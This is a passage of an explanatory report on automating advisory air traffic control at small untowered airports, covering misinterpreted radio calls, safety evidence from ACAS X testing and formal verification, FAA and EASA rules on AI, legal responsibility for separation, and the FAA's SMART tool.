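A controller that listened to this exchange could go wrong in three ways.

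- If it merges the two arrivals, as the transcript does, it expects the pilot on downwind to wait for the only aircraft on final. The state has one aircraft too few, and the controller stays silent because it sees no conflict.
- If it knows about both but takes "the traffic" to mean the farther one, the positions are right and the expected next move is wrong. The result is the same silence.
- If it has to choose from the fixed list of intentions in the 2025 study, the label is probably "base". That drops the word "after", so the controller expects an immediate turn and may issue an advisory that the pilot doesn't need.

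ADS-B would prevent the merging if both arrivals transmitted. The data that Darrell and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro lists only one inbound aircraft, so the second was either not transmitting or missing from the table. Gemini's verdict against the pilot in the pattern had a confidence of 0.91 and did not mention a second arrival.

Aircraft positions don't help with the other two errors until it is nearly too late, because a pilot who will wait for one aircraft and a pilot who will wait for two fly the same track for 40 seconds.

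The effect of the misunderstanding can be calculated with the traffic-pattern model's penalties. Suppose turning base in front of the farther aircraft leads to a conflict with a discounted penalty of 950. An advisory to extend the downwind leg has a penalty of 100 (β = 0.1), and the pilot follows it with probability 0.95. Ignoring it does harm only if the pilot was going to turn in front of the farther aircraft. If the probability of that turn is *p*, the expected penalty is 950*p* without the advisory and 100 + 0.05 × 950*p* with it.

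| Controller's belief that the pilot will wait for both | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of advising | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 102.4 | Silence |
| 83% | 161.5 | 108.1 | Advise |
| 50% | 475 | 123.8 | Advise |
| 10% | 855 | 142.8 | Advise |

The controller should issue an advisory whenever its doubt about a pilot's intention exceeds about 11 percent. Since the 2025 system mislabels 17 percent of intentions, a controller that included this error rate in its belief would issue the advisory, while one that treated the label as certain would not. Discarding the uncertainty between the speech system and the policy is therefore dangerous. A language model can avoid this by passing on several possible readings with a probability for each. However, assigning 17 percent doubt to every call would make the controller issue advisories very often.

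A short statement of fact might work better than an advisory here. "Two aircraft on final, one mile and three miles" would let the pilot on downwind correct the plan and would help everyone else listening. The traffic-pattern model has no such action, because each of its messages directs one aircraft to a location.

### Addressing the right pilot

To give advice, the controller has to call an aircraft by a name its pilot will recognize. An airliner uses its flight number, which matches its ADS-B identity. A private aircraft can go by several names, such as "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" and "Skyhawk" in an example from the 2025 study. The study finds that pilots at these airports mostly use model names, because others can look for a Skyhawk but can't read a tail number from a mile away.

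An automated controller could look up an aircraft's model from its transmitted tail number and call it "Skyhawk on right downwind". This is ambiguous if two Skyhawks are on downwind. The lookup isn't possible for some aircraft with 978 MHz ADS-B equipment, whose pilots may transmit a temporary, self-assigned address and no call sign if they have no flight plan and aren't using air traffic services. The controller can still track such an aircraft, but has to refer to it by position alone.

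Matching a voice to the wrong track makes the controller misjudge what both pilots intend. Suppose one of two Skyhawks announces a full-stop landing and the controller attributes the call to the other. The controller then expects the wrong aircraft to leave the runway and treats the one that will stop as equally likely to take off again. With speakers identified correctly 94.8 percent of the time, this happens about once in 19 calls. The tracks and a direction finder could catch many of these errors, for example when a "downwind" call is attributed to an aircraft on the other side of the field.

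If the controller misaddresses an advisory, the wrong pilot may follow it. The traffic-pattern model does not represent this error. Its α accounts for a pilot who ignores an advisory, but the model assumes that every other pilot behaves as if no advisory had been issued.

The message also has to fit on the frequency. If four pilots in a pattern make three calls a minute between them, and each call lasts five seconds, they fill a quarter of the time. Three equally busy airports sharing the frequency would fill three quarters of it before the controller transmits. The controller can wait for a gap, but its advice gets older while it waits. If it doesn't wait, both its message and the pilot's may become unreadable.

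Long messages make this worse. Darrell and colleagues provide a model advisory for a Cessna one mile from the runway that is converging with another aircraft on short final. With the call signs spelled out, it has about 63 words and takes 25 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary speaking rate. The Cessna's pilot hears "go around immediately" after about 17 seconds, by which time the aircraft, at 85 knots, has flown 0.4 of the remaining mile. The language models took 2 to 7.5 seconds per scenario. The wording suits post-flight review, the study's main purpose, but a live system would have to put the call sign and the action first.

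The 2025 study leaves open how software should compose a correct and informative call, and it does not cover pilots' replies. A controller that asks pilots to read back an advisory would learn at once whether the intended pilot heard it, but the readback would take another five seconds on the frequency. Otherwise, the controller has to wait for the aircraft's track to change, which could take a minute if the advisory was to keep flying straight.

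### Pilots who can't hear

Some pilots will not hear any message because they have no radio, have tuned the wrong frequency or have turned the volume down. The controller can only guess this when a pilot ignores advisories, and can then direct the other aircraft around that pilot.

Radios and ADS-B are also likely to be missing together. An aircraft without an electrical system is exempt from ADS-B Out, and its pilot has at most a battery-powered handheld radio. A controller therefore often can't warn the aircraft it can't detect. A model that treats detection and compliance as independent would underestimate how often both fail.

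Control towers use colored lights to signal aircraft without radios, but pilots have no reason to look for a light at a field without a tower. A cockpit traffic display is another way to reach pilots, though not the pilot of a Cub with no equipment. An aircraft's ADS-B message includes whether it has ADS-B In, so a controller could tell which pilots might see traffic on a screen.

Another pilot's radio call may be the best way to detect these aircraft. In Darrell and colleagues' scenarios, aircraft without radios appear in the transcript only when someone else mentions them. A controller that could interpret "there's a yellow Cub on left base, not talking" could add the aircraft to its state even if no sensor had detected it, and warn any pilot about to turn final. It would have to estimate where the Cub was going from that sentence alone, and decide how long to keep it in the state if nobody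 mentioned it again.

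## How safety can be shown before a system is used

To put an automated controller into service, an engineer has to support three claims: the policy is the best one for its model, the software carries out that policy, and aircraft are safer with the system than without it. Dynamic programming establishes the first almost automatically, and software tests can establish the second. The third concerns real pilots and traffic, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

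*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the first version of the ACAS X logic had a much lower collision risk than TCAS but reversed its advisories nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter, the crew would have heard ten reversals in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The policy was optimal for its cost function, but that function penalized reversals too lightly. The designers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. After nine versions in 15 months, ACAS X reversed about a third as often as TCAS. All nine versions were optimal for their own cost functions, so the designers could not use optimality to choose among them.

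Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's traffic-pattern policies failed differently, when one that did well inside its model did worse than silence in a more realistic simulation.

The second claim can fail even if every entry in the table is correct. The ACAS X table holds costs for a grid of states, and the software blends the entries around the aircraft's actual state. Suppose "climb", "descend" and "level off" have costs of 0, 10 and 4 at one grid point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. Halfway between them the blended costs are 5, 5 and 4, so the software chooses "level off", which is best at neither point. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes this effect and notes that checking only the grid points does not cover it.

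### Why test flying cannot settle the third claim

Suppose collisions happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour. The chance of flying $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the test has to be so long that a system with exactly that rate would get through it without a collision only 5 percent of the time:

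$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system has no more than one collision per 10 million flight hours requires about 30 million hours of testing without a collision. A single collision during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Even a system ten times safer than the target would have a 26 percent chance of at least one collision in the first 30 million hours.

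An airport with four aircraft in the air for ten hours a day produces 14,600 flight hours a year. A hundred such airports would need about 20 years to reach 30 million hours, and any significant change to the software would restart the count. General aviation in the United States has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours. Even showing an improvement on that rate would take 12 million hours without a collision.

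Counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions shortens the test. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten ends in a collision. If that holds in a traffic pattern, an NMAC rate below one per million hours would be enough, and a test at the hundred airports could show it in about two years. But the system would be advising pilots there before anyone knew whether it was safe, and only simulation can supply that many hours beforehand.

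### Encounter models

Simulated aircraft need to behave realistically. For ACAS X, their behavior came from an *encounter model*, a statistical model that generates meetings between aircraft. Its builders searched nine months of radar recordings from much of the continental United States for pairs of aircraft that came near each other, then fitted a probability distribution to quantities such as altitude, speed and climb rate.

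The distribution has to preserve the relationships between these quantities. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate encounters that never happen. The builders used *Bayesian networks*, in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the values of a few others. One network draws the starting situation. A second draws each aircraft's next change of speed, climb or turn based on its current values, and the simulator repeats this step until the encounter ends.

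There are two main kinds of model. *Correlated* models generate both aircraft's tracks together, because controllers who separate traffic make the tracks depend on each other. *Uncorrelated* models draw each track independently and are used for aircraft flying under visual flight rules with no controller involved.

NMACs are rare even in simulation. If the chance of one is a billionth per encounter, a reliable estimate takes billions of runs. *Importance sampling* needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous events more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a pilot turns early in one run in 1,000, a tenth of early turns end in an NMAC, and nothing else causes one. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the designers would expect one NMAC. If they make half of the runs include an early turn, they would expect about 500 NMACs, and each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an NMAC. The estimated chance is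 still about one in 10,000, but with far less random error.

The figure of one early turn in 1,000 comes from the encounter model. If real pilots turn early once in 100 flights, the estimate is ten times too low. More simulation runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### How much the encounter set matters

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from three sets of simulated encounters that Lincoln Laboratory used to compare ACAS X with TCAS. The first set comes from the laboratory's correlated model of American airspace.

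| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (American radar) | 6.0 million | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

The difference between 17 and 54 percent must come from the encounters themselves, because it is too large to be chance. If every encounter counts equally, each of these probabilities is based on at least about 1,000 NMACs, which gives a random error of about 3 percent or less.

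In 2013, Holland and colleagues used the same American model and estimated a larger reduction of 59 percent. The designers changed the logic between the two studies, and the second aircraft may also have carried different equipment in the simulations.

The breakdown of the remaining risk is more useful for judging a new controller. For every 1,000 NMACs that would happen with no system, about 15 remain with ACAS X. It fails to prevent roughly seven of these, and its advisories cause the other eight. A system can therefore reduce overall risk and still cause some accidents, and the ACAS X team gave more attention to the accidents the system causes.

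Holland and colleagues evaluated unnecessary alerts mainly by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS advisories in 21 busy terminal areas. They also used small models of particular procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Unnecessary alerts are common enough to measure on recorded traffic, so the results depend less on a model.

### Searching for likely failures

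An average failure rate does little to help designers find out how a system fails. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues set up this search as an MDP in which a tester chooses the random events in the simulation, such as a turn by one pilot or a sudden climb by the other.

At each step, the tester's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen event. An encounter that ends in an NMAC adds a bonus, and one that ends without an NMAC incurs a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. For example, a failure that requires ten events with a probability of 0.1 each has a joint probability of one in 10 billion. A failure that requires one event with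 a probability of one in a million and nine with a probability of 0.5 each is about 20 times more likely, so it would earn a higher total reward.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so they could test the prototype software as the FAA supplied it, without access to its internal workings.

A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision in 18. The search looks for the worst plausible chance events, so this is not a failure rate. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began the advised climb from below the other aircraft.

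The search also covered 100 encounters among three aircraft and found 25 NMACs. Some occurred because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs when deciding which should climb and which should descend. On rare occasions, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages. They then get the same multiple-threat advisory and close in on one another at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

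A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 sequences in which ACAS X allowed an NMAC and TCAS did not, and 39 of the opposite kind. ACAS X sometimes failed where TCAS did not because it alerts later, which also spares pilots many unnecessary advisories.

The simulated sensors had no errors, and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures in which a crew ignores an advisory. EUROCONTROL's data suggest that crews often do.

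### The order of steps for ACAS X

The FAA's program office began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. The steps that followed overlapped, and the designers often returned to an earlier step after finding problems in a later one.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Modeling and tuning | Designers ran nine versions of the logic through the encounter models in 15 months |
| Outside analysis | Other groups stress-tested prototypes and tried to prove them safe |
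| Scripted flights | Test crews flew 279 planned encounters in two campaigns |
| Operational evaluation | Pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months |
| Standard | RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X on September 20, 2018 |
| Approval | The FAA issued instructions to manufacturers and approves each type of installation |
| Monitoring | Equipped aircraft broadcast every resolution advisory for later study |

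The 279 scripted encounters were meant to check the simulators against real flight and to collect pilots' opinions of the alerts. They were far too few to estimate a collision rate. The operational evaluation then exposed faults that earlier testing had missed, including some in the logic for traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. The equivalent trial for TCAS led its designers to raise the altitude below which the system stops alerting.

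RTCA's committee included regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers. It worked with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, so that one standard would serve both the United States and Europe. The standard contains the logic as computer code, which makes the second claim easier to support. A manufacturer's software only has to look up values in a supplied table, whereas TCAS required each manufacturer to translate a long set of rules.

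Approval also covers procedures. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them otherwise, and a controller who learns of the advisory must stop giving that aircraft separation instructions. An automated controller for small airports would need a similar rule, because some aircraft there carry collision-avoidance equipment whose advisories could conflict with the controller's instructions.

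### What was proved about ACAS X

A simulation samples encounters, while a mathematical proof covers every encounter that satisfies its assumptions. Jeannin and colleagues worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, meaning the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid an NMAC. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the central theorem in a form that, with lighter notation, reads

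$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [\,((\mathit{advisory};\ ?L\ \cup\ \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion})^*\,]\ \mathit{nocol}$$

Here $L$ means that the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advisory, and *init* is a set of simple conditions on the constants. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means "any number of times". If an encounter starts in a safe region, no NMAC will occur, however many times the system keeps its advisory or issues a new safe one, the pilot accelerates as advised, and the aircraft move.

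The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed and vertical rate.
- The equipped aircraft does not turn.
- Its pilot starts to comply within a set delay, typically five seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, and continues to comply.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the table's advisories at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a three-second pilot delay, the table gave an unsafe advisory at 15.2 billion points (2.3 percent) where a safe one existed. Some of the remaining points had no safe advisory, so the table gave a safe one at less than 97.7 percent of all points.

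In one counterexample, simple enough to check by hand, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second, so they will meet horizontally in 22 seconds. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the equipped aircraft climbs at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would cross in altitude early and pass about 1,020 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The equipped aircraft levels off after gaining 155 feet, the other descends 1,110 feet, and they pass about 65 feet apart. The cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the designers then worked to improve.

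Many of the counterexamples are less serious because ACAS X would have changed its advisory later, which the first analysis did not allow for. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the proofs to later advisories. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots and prove that the equipped aircraft always has a maneuver that avoids a collision if it starts in a safe region and the other aircraft's acceleration stays within a limit. However, the table may still recommend a different maneuver.

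### Neural networks in place of the table

Replacing a table with a neural network saves memory, but the second claim must then be shown again because the network only approximates the policy. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, note that researchers have verified about 50 properties of the best-known ACAS Xu networks. One is that the network gives no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Such checks cover one decision at a time, but an encounter involves a series of decisions.

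Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, checked networks for a simplified collision avoidance system against safe regions that allow for a later change of advisory. They divided the unsafe part of the state space into 42,032 pieces and used a verification program to search each piece for states where a network would give an unsafe advisory while a safe one was available. The program found such states in 3,957 pieces, about 9 percent. In two thirds of those, the network gave no alert.

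Some of these failures occur because the test is strict. At certain points, "climb" is the only safe advisory on one side and "descend" is the only one on the other, and a network passes only if it switches exactly there. The study also assumed that pilots respond immediately.

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) calculate an upper limit on the chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), rather than a yes-or-no answer about safety. They divide the state space into cells and use a verification program to find every advisory the network might give within each cell. They then use dynamic programming to calculate the chance of an NMAC, assuming the worst of those advisories. If a cell could produce two advisories with NMAC chances of 1 and 4 percent, the method uses 4 percent. Smaller cells near the boundaries between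 advisories keep the limit from becoming too high to be useful.

The limit holds only if pilots behave as the model assumes. The simulated pilot accelerates the wrong way 20 percent of the time, but the model makes a new random draw every second, so the chance of five wrong seconds in a row is only 0.03 percent. A real pilot who has misunderstood "descend" as "climb", by contrast, will probably keep climbing.

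### What a case for a small airport would need

Existing encounter models don't suit a traffic pattern, where pilots space themselves behind one another. An uncorrelated model generates each aircraft's track independently, and a correlated model learns from aircraft that controllers are separating. Both typically generate only two aircraft, but in the Half Moon Bay conflict, the pilot in the pattern probably waited for one arrival and then turned in front of another.

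A better model could start from recordings like the 111 days of traffic at Pittsburgh-Butler, although the rates of rare behavior would remain uncertain. The calculation used for flight hours applies here too. If 5,000 recorded circuits contain no turn in the wrong direction, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 1,700, or about one a month at an airport with 50 circuits a day.

Recordings cannot show how pilots will behave once a system advises them, so experiments are needed. If pilots follow 95 percent of advisories, about 460 advisories are enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points. At one advisory a minute, a busy airport would produce that many in a day. The sample would have to include many different pilots, because 460 advisories given to five instructors would reveal little about how often visiting pilots comply.

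It is harder to measure whether pilots look out less when they expect a warning. Suppose that pilots at an airport fail to resolve 100 conflicts a year without help. In 10 of these, the controller can't detect one of the aircraft. It resolves 80 percent of the other 90, so 28 remain. If pilots who rely on the system fail to resolve twice as many conflicts themselves, 56 remain. If they fail to resolve four times as many, 112 remain, and the system has made the airport more dangerous. A short trial with alert volunteers would not detect this, because reliance develops over months.

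The trials could proceed in stages, as they did for ACAS X. Pilots could first fly linked simulators with the controller advising them. The controller could then run at a real airport without transmitting, which would test its tracking and show how often it would have issued advisories, though not how pilots would react. A supervised trial with live advisories would come last.

Every airliner with ACAS Xa uses the same logic, but airports differ in runway layout, pattern direction, terrain and the share of student pilots. If each airport has its own policy, each policy needs its own safety evidence. The alternative is to test one policy on a wide range of simulated airports and allow it only at airports where recorded traffic falls within that range.

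Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's table would be easier to check formally than ACAS X because it has only 531,441 states. A computer could quickly confirm, for example, that no advisory sends an aircraft to an occupied location when a free one is available. But aircraft in different locations can be only 90 meters apart, so the check would have to use actual distances to support the third claim.

### Current FAA and European positions on machine learning

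A table computed from a written model can be shown to be safe in the same way as ACAS X. This is harder for functions that learn from data, such as speech recognition or aircraft detection by camera, because engineers traditionally check aviation software against written requirements, and the individual numbers inside a trained network cannot be traced to any requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

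In 2024 the FAA published its first plan for AI safety, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which requires AI to be shown safe before it is used in aviation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* explains that the plan distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting and may drift away from the behavior that regulators approved. Even a learned system needs new evidence of safety for each update, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. A controller retrained for every airport would therefore need new evidence each time.

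The FAA's first artificial intelligence roadmap gives no dates for approvals (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). An American research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne systems that use these technologies.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and were open for public comment for three months. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would write the general framework into the regulations for particular areas of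 aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the first document as a proposed amendment.

The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning and generative AI are left for a later extension. A speech recognizer trained on labeled radio calls would probably fall within the first framework. A language model that interprets those calls, or a control policy learned by trial and error, would not be covered until the extension. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists aerodromes (airports) among the areas that could be covered later.

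## Advising pilots, instructing them, and flying without them

How much evidence a system needs depends partly on how much authority it has. An automated controller could advise pilots, as Mahboubi and Kochenderfer propose, or give instructions that pilots must obey. Aircraft could also fly themselves among human pilots, with no controller. US law assigns responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, but on the assumption that pilots and controllers are people.

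### Who answers for separation

Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how it flies. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule to the extent the emergency requires. Section 91.113 requires everyone flying in good visibility to look out for other aircraft and avoid them, even when a controller is giving instructions. It also gives an aircraft on final approach the right of way over others in the air and on the ground, and an aircraft in distress the right of way over all others.

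An advisory system fits the existing flight rules, though its operator would need a license to transmit on the CTAF. A pilot who hears "extend downwind" can follow the advice or not, and is legally responsible for the result either way. A pilot who turns into another aircraft at the system's suggestion is still responsible for failing to avoid it.

Issuing binding instructions would require much more regulatory change than advising pilots. Section 91.123 forbids pilots to act against an air traffic control instruction except in an emergency, though it lets them deviate from a clearance to follow a TCAS advisory. The regulations define air traffic control as a service operated by the appropriate authority, which doesn't exclude software. But a different part requires tower controllers to hold a certificate, and holders must be at least 18 and speak English. The FAA would have to change that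 rule or grant an exemption. It would also have to establish controlled airspace with a radio requirement around each airport, which would exclude aircraft without radios unless they had permission in advance.

A binding system would take over the landing order and the use of the runway. Pilots would still do the rest of the job, including looking out for one another, as they do in Class D airspace today.

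An autonomous aircraft raises a different problem because no one aboard can see and avoid other aircraft. Its operator has to either persuade the FAA that sensors can do this well enough or obtain a waiver. The operator also has to name a pilot in command, most simply a remote pilot who supervises from the ground. The rules for small drones already require a remote pilot in command, and they require drones to yield to all other aircraft.

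| Arrangement | Who answers for separation | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises pilots | The pilots | No flight rule |
| The system's instructions bind pilots | The system's operator for landing order and runway use, the pilots for seeing and avoiding | Airspace class, radio requirement, rules on who may act as a controller |
| Aircraft fly themselves | The remote pilot or operating company for its own aircraft, other pilots for theirs | A substitute for a pilot's eyes that the FAA accepts |

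### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS directed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend.

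The freighter's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision if its logic had recognized that the Tupolev was not complying and told the freighter to climb instead. The logic didn't allow that reversal then, but the designers later added it. The controller could not have known in time that the two instructions conflicted, because TCAS advisories sounded only in the cockpits. The freighter's crew reported its descent by radio about 13 seconds before the impact, while the controller was busy with another flight.

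The German investigators also found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, told crews to follow TCAS even when it conflicts with a controller. Crews are therefore now expected to obey a TCAS "advisory." An advisory system at a small airport could also become binding in practice, without any change in FAA rules, if an insurer or a court began to treat ignoring it as negligence.

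### A second voice on the frequency

Either instruction would probably have worked if both crews had acted on it. At an airport without a tower, pilots often make a workable plan over the radio before any system transmits.

In the earlier example, two aircraft are level with each other on opposite downwind legs and will meet on final approach if both turn base now or both extend. Suppose the pilots have agreed that the left-hand aircraft will turn first, but the system misses the call and chooses the reverse order. It can address one pilot or both, and each pilot it addresses complies with the same probability, independently of the other.

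| Chance that a pilot follows the system over the agreed plan | Conflict if the system addresses one pilot | Conflict if it addresses both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Without the system, the chance of a conflict would be zero. When the system addresses one pilot, as the traffic-pattern model requires, better compliance makes a conflict more likely. The traffic-pattern model gave the opposite result, that a cooperation factor above 0.5 always helped, because its pilots never have a plan of their own for the system to disrupt.

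How much this matters depends on how often the system contradicts a sound plan. Suppose pilots settle 90 of every 100 potential conflicts themselves. The system detects 80 percent of the other ten, and the pilot it advises complies 90 percent of the time, so it resolves 7.2 of them. If it contradicts a share *c* of the 90 sound plans, it creates 90 × *c* × 0.9 = 81*c* new conflicts. It therefore creates as many conflicts as it resolves when *c* is about 9 percent. The speech and language models in the 2025 study from Pittsburgh-Butler mislabeled 17 percent of pilots' intentions. Many of those errors would not lead to a contradictory advisory, but the 9 percent limit leaves little room for those that do.

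The estimate also leaves out the other pilot, who would hear the advisory and could object. That chance to object is the main advantage a small airport has over the situation at Überlingen. A pilot can answer "unable, I'm following the Skyhawk" in a few seconds, and conflicts in the pattern usually develop over a minute or two.

The case still supports several design choices. Pilots need to know beforehand whether the system's advice or their agreed plan takes priority, and in an advisory system it should be the plan. The system should therefore monitor the CTAF and stay silent when the plan is safe. It should also avoid contradicting the right-of-way rules, since pilots will fall back on them when unsure. The traffic-pattern model's cost function doesn't include right of way, so its policy could send around an aircraft on final to make room for one on downwind. A penalty for such advice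 would fix that.

The safest advisories work even if only one pilot follows them. A go-around opens a gap even if the other aircraft does nothing, while swapping the landing order requires both pilots to comply. If the addressed pilot doesn't comply, the system has to drop its plan and work from what the aircraft is actually doing, which TCAS did not do.

### SMART and the role of AI in American air traffic control

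The FAA's most prominent AI project, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), forecasts hours to weeks ahead where traffic will exceed capacity, but it does not separate aircraft. According to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026), it combines 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. The FAA began using it around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026.

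FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's forecasts and send scheduling proposals to the agency's command center in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. On November 10, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centers. It reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, or 30 hours of flying in total over seven weeks.

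None of this applies to a training aircraft flying circuits. According to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, the tool focuses on airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The software also works on schedules, whereas a controller for the traffic pattern has to act within seconds.

American officials have been firm that this division will last. When CBS News asked whether AI would replace controllers, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered "hell no", Travel Tomorrow (2026) reports. In September, he described AI as a source of information for controllers and promised "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan's *Duffy* (2026). Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, also says in the AVweb article that "humans will separate airplanes."

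In an October 9 letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers objected to how the FAA introduced the tool. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days before, or not at all. They cited research showing that people, especially overworked ones, rely too much on automated recommendations, and asked whether controllers can override a recommendation once local managers have accepted it. They also pointed to a White House memorandum that classifies AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators.

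Representative Don Beyer had said a week earlier that talking with the FAA administrator eased some worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*), but he still joined the call for a pause (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*).

The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider rollout, but the FAA went nationwide on day 50. In a message dated November 24, a group of 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive proof of validation, and they raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that a nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as the cause. SMART does not feed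 the air traffic control system directly.

The complaint about missing evidence seems fair, since the FAA could answer it by publishing its evaluation. The possible harm is limited, though, because a bad forecast would delay flights or overload a sector, and a manager and then a controller could catch the error before two aircraft came close. An automated controller for small airports would have no manager or human controller to catch its errors, so the same questions about testing, overrides and accountability would matter more. The memorandum covers federal agencies, so it might not apply to a system run by a town or a private company.

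In *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, Rose (2026) notes a different criticism, that SMART does not solve the larger problems of air traffic control, such as the shortage of controllers. The shortage also makes new staffed towers at small airports less likely, which is an argument for automation there.

### Aircraft that land themselves in an emergency

Small aircraft can already land without a pilot's help, but only in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland engages when someone aboard presses a button, when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or when the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport, flies there, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. In October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), and American and European regulators had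 just approved it for the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

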